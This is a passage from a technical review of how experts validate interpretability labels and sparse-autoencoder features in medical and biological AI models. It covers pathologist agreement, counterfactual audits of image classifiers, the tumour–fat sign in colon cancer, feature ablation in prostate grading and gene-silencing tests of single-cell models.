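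Agreement also varied widely between the nine explanations. Average kappa was 0.61 for individual glands and 0.50 for poorly formed glands, but about 0.18 for compressed glands and 0.15 for single cells. For comedonecrosis (dead tissue at the centre of a nest of tumour cells), kappa ranged from −0.05 in one panel to 0.85 in another, so a team with only one panel could have reported anything from no agreement beyond chance to strong agreement.

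Kappa tends to be low for rare findings, and single cells and comedonecrosis were among the rarest. But the raw areas also show little agreement. For the four explanations with the least agreement, 88 to 95% of the tissue in question was marked by only one of the three readers. *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading* (Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis, 2026) later used these annotations to name SAE features, but could not reliably model three of the nine morphologies because two readers had seldom marked the same tissue.

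Experts can agree less when a finding is smaller, even if the question stays the same. In *PathoGaze1.0* (2025), ten pathologists looked for cancer that had spread to lymph nodes. The average kappa between pairs was 0.77 on a mixture of normal slides and slides with large deposits, and 0.38 when the deposits were small. In a related experiment with nine pathologists, 13 of 14 judgements were wrong on slides that contained only isolated tumour cells, so agreement on those slides would not have been good evidence that the answer was right.

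### How much one expert's confirmation is worth

Kappa can be turned into a more practical number. Suppose two experts each accept a share $q$ of the labels they review. If the first expert has accepted a label, the chance that the second accepts it too is

$$P(\text{second accepts} \mid \text{first accepted}) = q + \kappa\,(1 - q)$$

When $q = 0.5$, the second expert has a 50% chance of accepting a label if the first expert's answer is unknown. If the first expert accepts the label, that chance rises to about 80% at the kappa for individual glands (0.61), but only to about 57% at the kappa for single cells (0.15). These percentages are only a rough guide because the kappas come from experts marking tissue, not accepting feature labels.

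One pathologist's judgement is therefore probably enough for a feature labelled "lymphocytes" or "fat". It is much less reliable for a label such as "hobnailing", or for the signs that experts used to link CytoSAE's features to one subtype of leukaemia. Researchers most need several readers for subtle patterns like these, but the studies that named them relied on one or two experts or didn't report how many they used.

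High agreement among interpretability researchers does not imply high agreement among domain experts. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two interpretability researchers independently rated whether explanations of 40 SAE features were plausible, with a kappa of 0.83. Their kappa was 0.58 on a second task, in which they chose a label for a relation.

### Choosing a reference standard

A team that asks several experts also has to decide how to combine their answers, and the rule it chooses can change the confirmation rate considerably. If each of three experts independently has a 60% chance of accepting any given label, a majority will accept about 65% of labels, but all three will accept only about 22%. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) notes that reporting guidance for medical AI recommends calling the combined result a "reference standard"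 rather than "ground truth" when labels are uncertain.

Using a single reader is cheapest. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) objects that a model trained on one reader's labels learns that person's version of a standard that nobody has fully written down. Single readers are fairly common even for commercial devices. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* covers 167 datasets that manufacturers and researchers used to test devices for eye images. One reader had labelled 17% of them, two readers 26%, and three or more 25%. The number was not specified for the rest.

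*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) gives good evidence that a panel's majority vote is more reproducible than a single expert's reading, though the majority can still be wrong. Six radiologists read 1,100 chest X-rays, first alone and then in two panels of three that discussed their disagreements online. Majority votes agreed with each other better than individual readers did for all six findings, and discussion improved agreement further for some.

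Some teams have a senior expert settle disagreements, but this adds little if the expert has already seen the others' labels. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a senior expert saw three colleagues' labels before deciding and chose the majority's answer in all 115 treated cases. Nobody can tell whether the expert would have given the same answers without seeing the labels.

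*Ran Score* (2026) describes a vote in which at least four of six radiologists had to agree, with no adjudicator. Its team argues that this preserves the variability between readers. That is true of the individual votes, but the final label is the same whether the vote was four to two or unanimous.

Vote fractions keep that difference. If two of three readers mark an area as cribriform and the third marks it as poorly formed glands, the area's label is two thirds cribriform and one third poorly formed. Mittmann and colleagues call these soft labels. One of the ways they trained models on them was to minimise

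$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c$$

where $y_c$ is the share of readers who chose explanation $c$ and $p_c$ is the probability the model gives it. The loss is smallest when the model's probabilities match the readers' votes.

The team scored the models from 0 to 1 by how well the predicted areas for each Gleason pattern overlapped with the annotated ones. Models trained with this loss on the nine explanations scored 0.63 with soft labels and 0.17 with majority labels. When the team trained models directly on the three Gleason patterns, on which the readers mostly agreed, soft labels gave no great advantage. Soft labels also weren't enough to detect the rarest findings. GleasonXAI, trained on soft labels with a different loss, gave comedonecrosis some probability but consistently ranked another explanation above it.

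A vote fraction from three readers is a crude estimate, because it can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1. But in reviews of features, publishing the individual votes takes no extra work, and anyone who prefers a majority or unanimous vote can calculate it from them.

### Features on which experts split

*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* recommends treating disagreement between annotators "as a signal rather than noise", and *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for scoring models against probabilities instead of a single answer. There is a good argument for doing the same with features. If pathologists give a feature different names, it may be polysemantic, and each of them may have noticed a different meaning. Recording only the majority's name would hide this.

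Reviewers can also disagree because they need more information. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 29,511 cases in which physicians had judged whether an AI's answer to a health question met a given criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of them. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. This suggests that a team could resolve some disagreements by improving the display, as PICASSO's team did with its series of generated images. A better display probably wouldn't resolve most of them, because missing context and ambiguous phrasing explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

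The opposing argument is that a label has failed the test if experts split on it. A team that treats every split as interesting can never be wrong about a label, and an auditor needs to know whether to rely on it. However, *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) explains for diagnoses that where experts often disagree, even a good expert will often miss the majority's answer. An automatic label that fails to match a divided panel may therefore be no worse than an expert's, but a divided panel can't settle whether the label is right.

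In an audit, a feature with a split vote should count as unvalidated. In research, the split is worth following up by checking whether the experts agree on real images. If they agree on real examples of hobnail cells but disagree about the "hobnail" feature, the problem is in the label or the feature, and the team should rewrite the label or drop it. If they disagree on the real examples too, adding more pathologists will only measure the disagreement more precisely. The label then needs a test that doesn't rely on visual judgment, such as a measurement of gene activity in the same tissue.

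## Physicians working out what image classifiers rely on

Experts who review SAE features usually start with a feature and have to find out what it represents and whether the model uses it. Between 2021 and 2023, three research groups started instead with an image classifier's classifications. They looked for visible properties associated with those classifications and asked physicians to describe and explain the properties, without giving them a label to accept or reject.

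Two of the groups used counterfactuals, which are generated versions of real images, altered so that the classifier gives a different output, such as "malignant" instead of "benign". The classifier may be relying on any difference that a physician can describe between the versions. Both groups call such a difference an attribute. An attribute is a property of images, not a direction in a model's internal activity, so it isn't a feature in the SAE sense. But it comes with evidence that many SAE labels lack, because the classifier's output changed when the image did.

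### Two dermatologists and five skin-lesion classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, examined how five classifiers distinguish melanoma, the deadliest skin cancer, from harmless lesions that resemble it. Two, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, were phone apps that anyone could download. DeepDerm and ModelDerm came from academic research, and SIIM-ISIC was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. None performed satisfactorily on a set of images new to all five.

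For each classifier $f$, the team trained an image generator $G$ that takes a real image $x$ and a target output $t$. The generated image had to look real and meet two further conditions:

$$f(G(x,t)) \approx t \qquad\qquad G(G(x,t),\,f(x)) \approx x$$

The first condition means that the classifier gives the altered image the target output. The second means that the generator can turn the altered image back into the original, which keeps the lesion recognisable. An earlier version of the method also pushed the generated images to resemble real images with the target output, so the generator could add changes that did not affect the classifier's output. DeGrave and colleagues removed that pressure, so a visible difference is more likely to affect the output.

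The generator produced a benign and a malignant version of each image. The team used 100 images taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument for examining skin) and 92 ordinary photographs, which gave 960 pairs across the five classifiers. Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, examined the pairs independently, without knowing which version was which or which classifier a pair came from. They first described the differences in their own words. The team then grouped their terms into a list to speed up the remaining work, but the dermatologists could still add new terms.

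Many of the attributes were medically sound. The most common was darker pigment in the lesion, which the dermatologists noted in most pairs. Most of the classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. Some also responded to an irregular pigment network, more colours or a blue-white veil over the lesion, all of which dermatologists look for.

Other attributes had little or no medical justification. Several classifiers responded to a pink tint across the whole image, and Scanoma and ModelDerm were more likely to rate a lesion benign when the skin had prominent grooves. Hair on the surrounding skin usually made a "benign" prediction more likely in dermatoscope images. The medical relevance of a few attributes was debatable. For example, brown spots on the surrounding skin may reflect years of sun exposure, which raises the risk of melanoma, but they don't appear in established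 guidelines for diagnosing it.

A dermatologist can help interpret attributes such as the pink tint. It often covered the image evenly, which suggests lighting or camera settings rather than inflammation. A machine learning researcher might reasonably have labelled it "redness", which is a real clinical sign. The team tested the tint's effect by shifting the colours of all 20,260 dermatoscope images in its collection. When the images were pinker, DeepDerm predicted benign more often and Scanoma predicted malignant more often, as the dermatologists' notes had implied. This is good evidence of a shortcut, meaning a pattern that helps a classifier on its training data for reasons unrelated to the disease. The team had no equally reliable way to alter most of the other attributes, such as the pigment network, without changing something else.

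A classifier can also use a medically relevant attribute in the wrong direction. On dermatoscope images, a type it had never trained on, ModelDerm treated darker lesions as less likely to be melanoma. Labeling the feature only "pigmentation" would have hidden this error.

When the skin around a lesion looked darker, predictions shifted towards "malignant", most clearly for the SIIM-ISIC classifier, which was trained only on images of light skin. The dermatologists couldn't tell whether the cause was skin tone, shadows or exposure, because the generated images don't separate these. Any of them could harm patients with dark skin, since cameras often reproduce dark skin poorly.

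The frequency counts are also a rough guide to what most affects a classifier's output, because an attribute's count depends partly on how easily a dermatologist can see it. The reviewers may have missed a subtle change with a large effect. Agreement with dermatologists also doesn't guarantee accuracy. Scanoma's outputs best matched the two reviewers' judgments of which version looked more malignant, but other classifiers predicted melanoma better.

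*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*. One of the same laboratories later produced PICASSO, in which pathologists used series of generated images to name features.

### Google's interdisciplinary panel

Dermatologists already know how to recognise melanoma, so they could compare the classifiers' attributes with the ones they use themselves. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues at Google (2023) examined eight tasks on eye photographs, retinal images and chest X-rays, including some that physicians don't learn to do. One of their classifiers predicts low levels of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, from a photograph of the outside of the eye.

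StylEx is a generator that learned to redraw images without changing the classifier's output. Each of its 5,952 internal controls can alter the image in a different way. The researchers discarded the first 2,048, which tended to make coarse and unrealistic changes. They turned each of the others up and down on 1,000 images and kept those that often moved the classifier's prediction by more than 0.15 in a consistent direction. This left about ten controls, or attributes, per classifier. Because StylEx changes one attribute at a time, a physician doesn't have to untangle several differences.

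A panel then discussed what each attribute was and why it might help the classifier. The panel included an ophthalmologist for the eye images, a cardiothoracic radiologist for the X-rays, machine learning engineers and social scientists. The clinical specialist described each attribute first, and the social scientists read those notes before adding their own. The medical description of each type of image therefore depended heavily on one person.

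| What the classifier predicts | Attribute and its effect on the prediction | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | Spokes in the lens raise it | Known sign |
| Smoking | Wider retinal veins raise it | Known association |
| High blood pressure | Narrower retinal arteries raise it | Known association |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | An enlarged left side of the heart raises it | Known sign |
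| Poor blood sugar control | Paler eyelid edges raise it | Possibly new |
| Male sex | More visible blood vessels behind the retina raise it | Opposite of earlier research; perhaps peculiar to the dataset |
| Low haemoglobin | Thicker eyeliner raises it | Confounder |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Poor exposure raises it | Probably due to how staff took the X-ray |
| Poor blood sugar control | A thicker pale ring around the cornea lowers it | Probably due to which patients stayed in the screening programme |
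| Black race | Higher collarbones lower it | Probably due to how staff took the X-ray |

In the eyeliner case, the machine learning researchers had described the attribute as "eye makeup". The medical expert pointed out that women wear more eye makeup than men and more often have low haemoglobin, which makes sex a confounder. The classifier had also learned to predict sex, and adding eyeliner raised its prediction of "female", which supports this explanation. The social scientists added that the pattern might change with darker skin or other colours of eyeliner.

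Understanding the X-ray cases required knowing how hospitals take the images. Patients who can stand usually have an X-ray taken from back to front. Staff X-ray very ill patients in bed, from front to back, using a portable machine whose exposure varies more. A classifier can therefore use bad exposure as a sign that the patient is seriously ill. An engineer who saw the counterfactuals would notice only that the picture had become lighter or darker.

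The social scientists' input mattered most when the classifier predicted race. The classifier was more likely to predict that a patient was Black when the bones were more conspicuous, and the medical expert suggested that differences in bone density might explain this. The panel declined to treat this as a biological difference between races, because nutrition and environmental exposure also affect bone density and the dataset included neither.

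The paler eyelid edge is the panel's best candidate for a new sign. It might reflect disease in the oil glands of the eyelids, which is more common in people with diabetes. But the evidence is weak because the blood sugar classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.70, and the team wanted roughly 0.8 or more to be sure that a classifier had learned something relevant. The team presents the eyelid sign as a hypothesis and warns against using it alone for screening.

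A success rate is hard to draw from this study. One expert for each type of image chose which attributes the panel would discuss, partly by whether the change was clear and looked physiologically plausible. This probably removed some of the attributes that physicians would have found hardest to explain. Lang and colleagues also write that the experts could see some changes they couldn't describe or explain, but don't say how many.

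### Plausible explanations that were wrong

Corneal arcus, a pale ring around the cornea, was an unplanned test of the medical experts' explanations. They first saw the attribute without knowing whether it raised or lowered the model's predicted probability of poor blood sugar control. They noted that arcus becomes more common with age and that diabetes tends to become harder to control over time. By that reasoning, a thicker ring should have raised the predicted probability, but it lowered it.

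The better explanation came from researchers who had worked with the dataset before. All the photographs came from a Los Angeles programme that screens people with diabetes for eye disease and refers serious cases elsewhere, so the older patients who remain tend to be healthier. The team then plotted blood sugar and eye disease against age in the dataset, and the results were consistent with this explanation.

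The medical experts' first explanation was reasonable, but it failed because it described patients with diabetes in general rather than those who remained in the programme. If the classifier had responded in the expected direction, the panel would have had little reason to look further, even if the true cause was different.

The panel made a similar mistake about the collarbones. Collarbones sit higher on bedside X-rays, and Black patients in the United States are admitted to hospital at higher rates. The panel therefore expected more bedside X-rays of Black patients, and expected higher collarbones to raise the prediction of Black race, but they lowered it. A second medical explanation, based on bone density and curvature of the spine, also implied the wrong direction. One possible reason is that 76% of the X-rays of White patients in the dataset were front-to-back, compared with 69% of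 those of Black patients. Lang and colleagues say that this attribute needs further investigation.

The paper is inconsistent about exposure. Its results section links "abnormal" predictions to overexposed images, while its abstract and discussion link them to underexposed ones. The panel's explanation is that bedside X-rays come from sicker patients and vary more in exposure. This would fit a link to either overexposure or underexposure, so the direction the team observed isn't evidence for it.

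These episodes can't show how often physicians explain a pattern wrongly, but they suggest a way to measure it. A team could hide the direction of every effect, have the experts write down what they expect and why, and then count the correct predictions. It could also reverse the direction for some attributes and see whether the experts explain the false result just as readily. DeGrave and colleagues partly did this by having dermatologists describe the differences between images without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. But the suggestions about why a classifier might use hair or skin grooves were not made blind.

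### Tumour cells near fat

The fullest example comes from research on colon cancer, where physicians named a pattern a model had found, learned to score it themselves and then made the name more exact. For *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning* (2021), Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues trained a model on slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III disease to estimate their risk of dying from it. In two further groups of patients, the model's AUROC for death within five years was 0.70 and 0.69.

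Facts that pathologists already record, such as tumour depth and spread to lymph nodes, accounted for only 18% of the variation in the model's risk scores. To explain more of the variation, the team used a second model, which measures how similar two images are, to sort patches of tissue into 200 clusters. The amount of tissue from each cluster on a patient's slides accounted for 73% of the variation in one group of patients and 80% in the other. Ten clusters alone accounted for about 60%.

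Three pathologists described the ten clusters. The cluster with the highest risk contained small groups of abnormal tumour cells beside a large amount of fat. The team called it the tumour adipose feature (TAF), although it is a group of similar patches, not an SAE feature. Its patches had an average risk score of 2.76, compared with 0.97 for the next cluster. The description of another cluster, which was associated with lower risk, begins with "out of focus regions". Blur in a slide image doesn't lower a patient's risk, so this cluster may partly reflect how laboratories scanned the slides, although its link with the risk score was not statistically significant in the second group.

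Tumour depth can't fully explain why TAF is associated with worse survival. Much of the fat around the bowel lies beyond its muscle wall, so tumour cells beside fat may only mean that the tumour has grown deep, which pathologists already record. Wulczyn and colleagues therefore looked only at tumours in the same depth category, and TAF was still associated with worse survival.

Once the pathologists had named the pattern, other people could recognise it. In a test with 200 patches, two pathologists scored 87.0% and 90.5%, and three people who weren't specialists in tissue pathology scored between 90.0% and 95.5%. Expertise mattered for describing the cluster and for proposing depth as a rival explanation, but it made no visible difference to spotting the pattern in a small patch.

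Scoring a whole case is harder, because a pathologist has to search many slides and judge how much of the pattern they contain. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example patches and practised on other cases. They then scored the slides independently under an ordinary microscope, without knowing the patients' outcomes.

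The two pathologists chose the same grade out of four in 72% of cases. When they judged only whether TAF was widespread, they agreed in 90% of cases (kappa 0.69). Published kappas for tumour growth into small vessels, which pathologists assess routinely, are as low as 0.23 to 0.28 on standard slides. But the two had trained together, so pathologists elsewhere might agree less.

The table compares patients at each grade with the 138 who had no TAF, adjusting for tumour stage. A hazard ratio of 1.87 means that patients died at an 87% higher rate. The ranges are 95% intervals.

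| Amount of TAF | Patients | Hazard ratio, death from any cause | Hazard ratio, death from colorectal cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One area | 26 | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 31 | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 63 | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

L'Imperio and colleagues describe the link between TAF and survival as depending on quantity, but their results look more like a threshold effect. Only widespread TAF was associated with worse survival, although the two smaller groups had too few patients to rule out a modest effect. The main planned analysis compared the "several areas" and "widespread" groups, combined, with everyone else. The hazard ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause and 1.86 for death from colorectal cancer, but the latter was not statistically significant, and only 36 patients had died of the disease.

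The study is strong evidence that pathologists can learn a useful sign from a model, but it adds less to our understanding of the model. Wulczyn and colleagues had found that patches with TAF get high risk scores, but they did not change the fat or the tumour cells separately, so it is unclear which part of the pattern raises the score.

### From near fat to touching fat

Pathologists in Augsburg had meanwhile described a similar sign without using a model. They called it SARIFA and defined it by direct contact between tumour cells and fat cells, with no connective tissue or inflammation between them. Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024), in *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, checked how far the two signs overlap. Of 175 published TAF patches, 117 (67%) showed direct contact, including all 25 of the most typical ones, while none of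 the 125 patches without TAF did.

In many of the other TAF patches, connective tissue or inflammation separated the tumour from the fat. In some, only mucus from the tumour touched the fat, and in others the supposed tumour cells were immune cells or clusters of nerve cells. People who scored the patches by eye would be unlikely to discover these differences if the patches themselves were the standard for correct scores.

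Reitsam and colleagues examined 138 tumours that did not touch fat to find out whether being near it matters without contact. The 45 patients whose tumour cells lay close to fat did not have significantly shorter survival than the other 93. That suggests correcting the label from "tumour near fat" to "tumour touching fat". The correction is provisional because overall survival tended to be shorter in the 45, and 138 patients are too few to rule out a smaller effect. The team had also proposed the rival sign itself.

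Features from two models can have similar names but represent different things. In *Predicting lymph node metastasis from primary tumor histology and clinicopathologic factors* (2023), Krogue and colleagues reported machine-found patterns associated with the spread of colorectal cancer to lymph nodes. One also involves fat, but they describe it as mostly fat and inflammatory cells, with only occasional tumour cells. When Reitsam and colleagues reviewed 35 example patches, they found direct contact between tumour cells and fat in 11.

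Later research has mostly followed the corrected version. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) is a meta-analysis of seven groups with 5,932 patients in total. Direct contact between tumour and fat cells was associated with a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% interval 1.55 to 2.01), and the results differed little between groups. Agreement between pathologists, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.77 to 0.92. All six studies behind these figures were retrospective, and Reitsam was first or joint first author of three of them.

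The meta-analysis concerns the sign that pathologists defined, so it doesn't show that survival models respond to it. *Deep learning-based H&E-derived risk scores in colorectal cancer* (2026) offers some evidence that they do. Among more than 4,000 patients from four international groups, tumours with direct contact were more common in patients whom deep learning had rated high-risk. But so were tumours with poorly formed glands and tumours that shed small clusters of cells at their edge, both of which pathologists already associate with a worse outlook. The model might be responding to any of these signs, and comparing risk groups alone can't show which.

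## Testing labels by intervention, experimental data and new patients

Researchers can learn more than examples show by removing features from the model, comparing them with results from experiments in which biologists changed the cells, or using a label to make a prediction about new patients.

### Removing named features from a prostate grading system

Zafeiriou and colleagues tested the removal of features in a system that grades prostate biopsies. An SAE describes each 32-micrometre square of tissue with 2,048 features, and a second network uses all of them to assign a Gleason pattern. On biopsies from a new collection, the system's overall grades agreed with those of three pathologists (weighted kappa 0.75 to 0.80) almost as well as the pathologists' grades agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.84).

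The team named 69 of the features through a training procedure that used the pathologists' outlines from the GleasonXAI study, rather than by having a pathologist look at each feature. They trained the SAE further on 812 tissue cores, along with a small extra layer trained to predict the share of pathologists who had marked each morphology (a visible arrangement of the tumour) in each square. A penalty limited how many features this layer could use. Each feature the layer kept for a morphology took that morphology's name, and some features took more than one name.

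To measure how much the grades depend on a named set $S$, the team set the activations of its features to zero and let the second network grade the tissue again:

$$\text{effect}(S) = \frac{N(f_{S \to 0}) - N(f)}{N(f)}$$

Here $f$ is the full list of features, $f_{S \to 0}$ is the same list with the set switched off, and $N$ is the number of squares to which the network assigns the matching Gleason pattern. As a control, the team repeated this for each pattern with 20 random sets of unnamed features, each the same size as the named set and active about as often. The table gives the results for 100 biopsies.

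| Gleason pattern | Named features removed | Change in squares assigned the pattern | Range for 20 random removals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

Across all 506 test biopsies, removing the named features reduced the number of squares graded as each of the three patterns by 97.6%, 48.7% and 89.9%. A set would rank first among 21 by chance about 5% of the time, so the size of its lead over the other sets is stronger evidence than its rank. About half of the pattern 4 squares kept their grade, so the network also uses unnamed features to recognize this pattern.

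The control would be stricter if it used unnamed features that are active on the same tumours. Named features account for about 42% of the activation on tumour tissue and 12% elsewhere. A random feature that is active equally often may respond mainly to normal glands or connective tissue, in which case removing it would hardly affect a tumour's grade. However, removing the pattern 3 features raised the number of pattern 4 squares by 52%, so the network didn't just stop detecting cancer when it lost a lot of tumour activation.

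The test is unusually direct because the second network takes the SAE features as input. For most of the models discussed so far, researchers trained the SAE afterwards to describe a model that never used it, so the result of removing a feature also depends on how accurate that description is.

### Why a large effect doesn't confirm the name

Removing the cribriform features would have changed exactly as many squares if the team had called them "blue ink", because the formula for the effect doesn't include the set's name. The team uses the name only to choose which output to watch, since cribriform glands belong to pattern 4. But removing a feature for the holes in cribriform glands, or for some change in the tissue around them, could also lower the number of pattern 4 squares.

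To test the names, Zafeiriou and colleagues went back to the pathologists' outlines, using 203 cores they had kept out of the naming. For each feature and morphology they calculated a lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{\sum_t a_t v_t \,/\, \sum_t a_t}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_t v_t}$$

Here $a_t$ is the feature's activation on square $t$, $v_t$ is the share of readers who marked the morphology there, and $n$ is the number of squares. A lift of 5 means that readers marked the morphology five times as often where the feature is active as on average. If a feature's name is right, the morphology it is named for should have the highest lift.

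| Name of the set | Features | Features with the highest lift for that name | Effect of removal on the matching Gleason pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formed glands | 16 | 16 | −98% (pattern 3) |
| Cribriform glands | 24 | 20 | −32% (pattern 4) |
| Poorly formed and fused glands | 17 | 10 | −33% (pattern 4) |
| Cords | 15 | 14 | −69% (pattern 5) |
| Solid groups | 12 | 3 | −81% (pattern 5) |
| Comedonecrosis | 5 | 1 | −65% (pattern 5) |

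The last two columns show that a set of features can have a large effect on pattern 5 even when most of them are more closely tied to a morphology other than the one they are labelled with. Removing the five comedonecrosis features cuts pattern 5 by 65%, but four of the five are more closely tied to another morphology, because the set shares most of its features with cords (strands of tumour cells). The 65% cut alone therefore doesn't show that the network relies heavily on dead tissue inside tumours. The solid-group features have the largest effect on pattern 5, but only a quarter of them are most closely tied to solid groups.

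Most of the names still fit in a looser sense. For 64 of the 69 features, the morphology with the highest lift is one of the feature's names. This total is the sum of the third column, which counts no feature twice because each can have its highest lift for only one morphology. The agreement is good, but the team had also trained the features to match the readers' outlines.

MAIRA-2's steering tests had the opposite problem, with labels that fitted the examples but didn't predict how steering the feature would change a report. An auditor who claims that a model relies on comedonecrosis needs to show, for the same feature, that the label fits the examples and that it predicts the feature's effect on the model's output.

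### The same names on other tissue

New tissue can show whether a feature's name depends on peculiarities of the slides used to name it. Zafeiriou and colleagues added up the activations of the cribriform features to make a map, then applied it unchanged to biopsies from a hospital whose cribriform labels they had never used. The map identified image patches with cribriform glands with an AUROC of 0.85. Among pattern 4 patches only, where it had to distinguish cribriform glands from other forms of the same grade, the AUROC was 0.79. The second result tests the name better, because a feature for pattern 4 in general could do well on the first. But it is uncertain (95% interval 0.63 to 0.96) because the test set came from only 21 patients.

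The team tested the pattern 5 names on 101 new cores that six pathologists had graded. AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.92, depending on the pathologist. The team combined the maps for cords, solid groups and comedonecrosis into one, so a high score supports the name "pattern 5" but can't show that the three narrower names are right.

Repeating the whole naming procedure is another useful check, because SAEs trained on the same data can learn different features. Across seven runs, three of which started from a newly trained SAE, the accuracy of five of the six maps changed by less than 0.01, but the AUROC of the comedonecrosis map varied from 0.72 to 0.86.

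The feature may still be responding to some other sign that occurs with cribriform glands in every hospital. The scanner can also matter. On one of three scanners, the named features accounted for 31% of the activation on tumour tissue, compared with 38% on the other two, and the system's kappa with two of the pathologists fell to 0.66 and 0.63. Those biopsies have grades but no outlines of morphologies, so it is unclear whether the names also became less accurate.

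### Gene silencing and the single-cell atlases

Cell biologists have an advantage over pathologists in testing labels because they can switch off a gene in living cells and measure the effect on other genes. If a feature in a single-cell model represents the genes that a particular regulator controls, switching off that regulator should change the feature's activation.

For *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Ihor Kendiukhov trained SAEs on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT and released atlases of 82,525 and 24,527 features. Kendiukhov checked whether the 20 genes that activated each feature most overlapped with known groups of genes in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation. In Geneformer, 52.4% of features matched at least one group, and in scGPT 31.0% did. Geneformer's matched features had almost eight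 matching groups each on average, so a match rarely gave a feature a single name.

Kendiukhov then removed 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time and compared how much the model's predictions changed for genes in the feature's annotated process with how much they changed for all other genes. The median ratio of the first change to the second was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features had a ratio above 2. One feature, annotated as holding back cell specialisation, had a ratio of 114.5.

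These ratios support the labels less strongly than they seem to. Each label comes from the genes on which the feature is most active, and removing a feature will tend to disturb the model most where the feature was active. A ratio above 1 is therefore likely even if those genes are linked by something other than the process in the label. The median ratio in scGPT was 0.98, but Kendiukhov had not kept the original gene activities and set them all to the same value, so we can conclude little about scGPT from that result.

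The gene-silencing data, from a genome-wide experiment on a lab-grown line of leukaemia cells called K562, provide a more independent test. For each of 100 genes, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on data from 20 cells in which biologists had silenced that gene. Silencing changed at least one feature for 92 of the 100. Of these genes, 48 encode transcription factors, proteins that turn other genes up or down. A database called TRRUST lists the known targets of each transcription factor, and the features that responded matched those targets for only 3 of the 48.

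One possible explanation was that the SAE had been trained only on leukaemia cells. Kendiukhov trained new SAEs on a mixture that included immune, kidney and lung cells, and in the best layer the number of transcription factors that passed rose to 5 of 48. But none of the three that had passed originally passed again. If each test had a false-positive rate of 5%, two or three of the 48 would be expected to pass by chance.

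Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer has learned which genes tend to be active together but very little about which genes control which. That reading is reasonable, though TRRUST contains only a fraction of the real targets, and 20 cells per gene may be too few to detect small changes. The result counts transcription factors, so it doesn't give the share of features that passed. Many labels may still be accurate despite this result. For example, "cell division" may be a good name for a feature that responds to genes active during division, but a biologist would be wrong to read it as a claim about what starts division and use it to choose a gene to silence.

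### Cell lines and living tissue

Biological models often learn from cell lines, which are grown in a dish, but make predictions about cells in the body, which are different. *What Does a Chromatin Foundation Model Know About a Petri Dish?* (2026) looked for this difference in EpiBERT, which learns from DNA sequence and measurements of which stretches of DNA are open to regulators. The comparison covered six sets of samples from blood, liver and lymph tissue. The number of features that distinguished cell lines from tissue rose from 57 in an early layer to 215 in a late one.

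Removing such features had a large effect, 1.79 standard deviations according to *Auditing a Multi-Modal Chromatin Foundation Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, another account of the work. Steering the model from one context towards the other closed only 11.2% of the gap between its predictions, but this was about 4.5 times as much as random steering closed.

The features were also associated with regulators that biologists would expect, such as HNF4A in liver. This supports a label like "liver" more than "living tissue". A tissue sample contains several types of cell, many cell lines come from tumours, and different laboratories may have prepared the tissue samples and the cell lines. A feature for any of these differences could separate the two groups and have a large effect when removed. Technical differences are a realistic worry, since *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features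 in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports both biological and technical signals among the features of three single-cell models. Ali (2026) describes a similar problem with DNA models in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, saying that the field has no principled way to tell a real concept from a side effect of the sequence's composition.

### DNA fragment length in a blood test for Alzheimer's disease

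Goodfire, which helped name Evo 2's features, moved from studying features to a test on new patients. It worked with Prima Mente, a company that develops AI models of brain disease. Prima Mente trained its model Pleiades on human DNA sequences and on methylation, the chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Dying cells release short pieces of DNA, called cell-free DNA, into the blood. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes how the company used the model to detect Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease from blood samples.

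The Alzheimer's classifier was trained on data from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease. It combined Pleiades' output for many DNA fragments into a summary for each region of the genome, then combined the regions into a prediction for the person. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so Goodfire initially expected methylation to matter most, as *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) explains.

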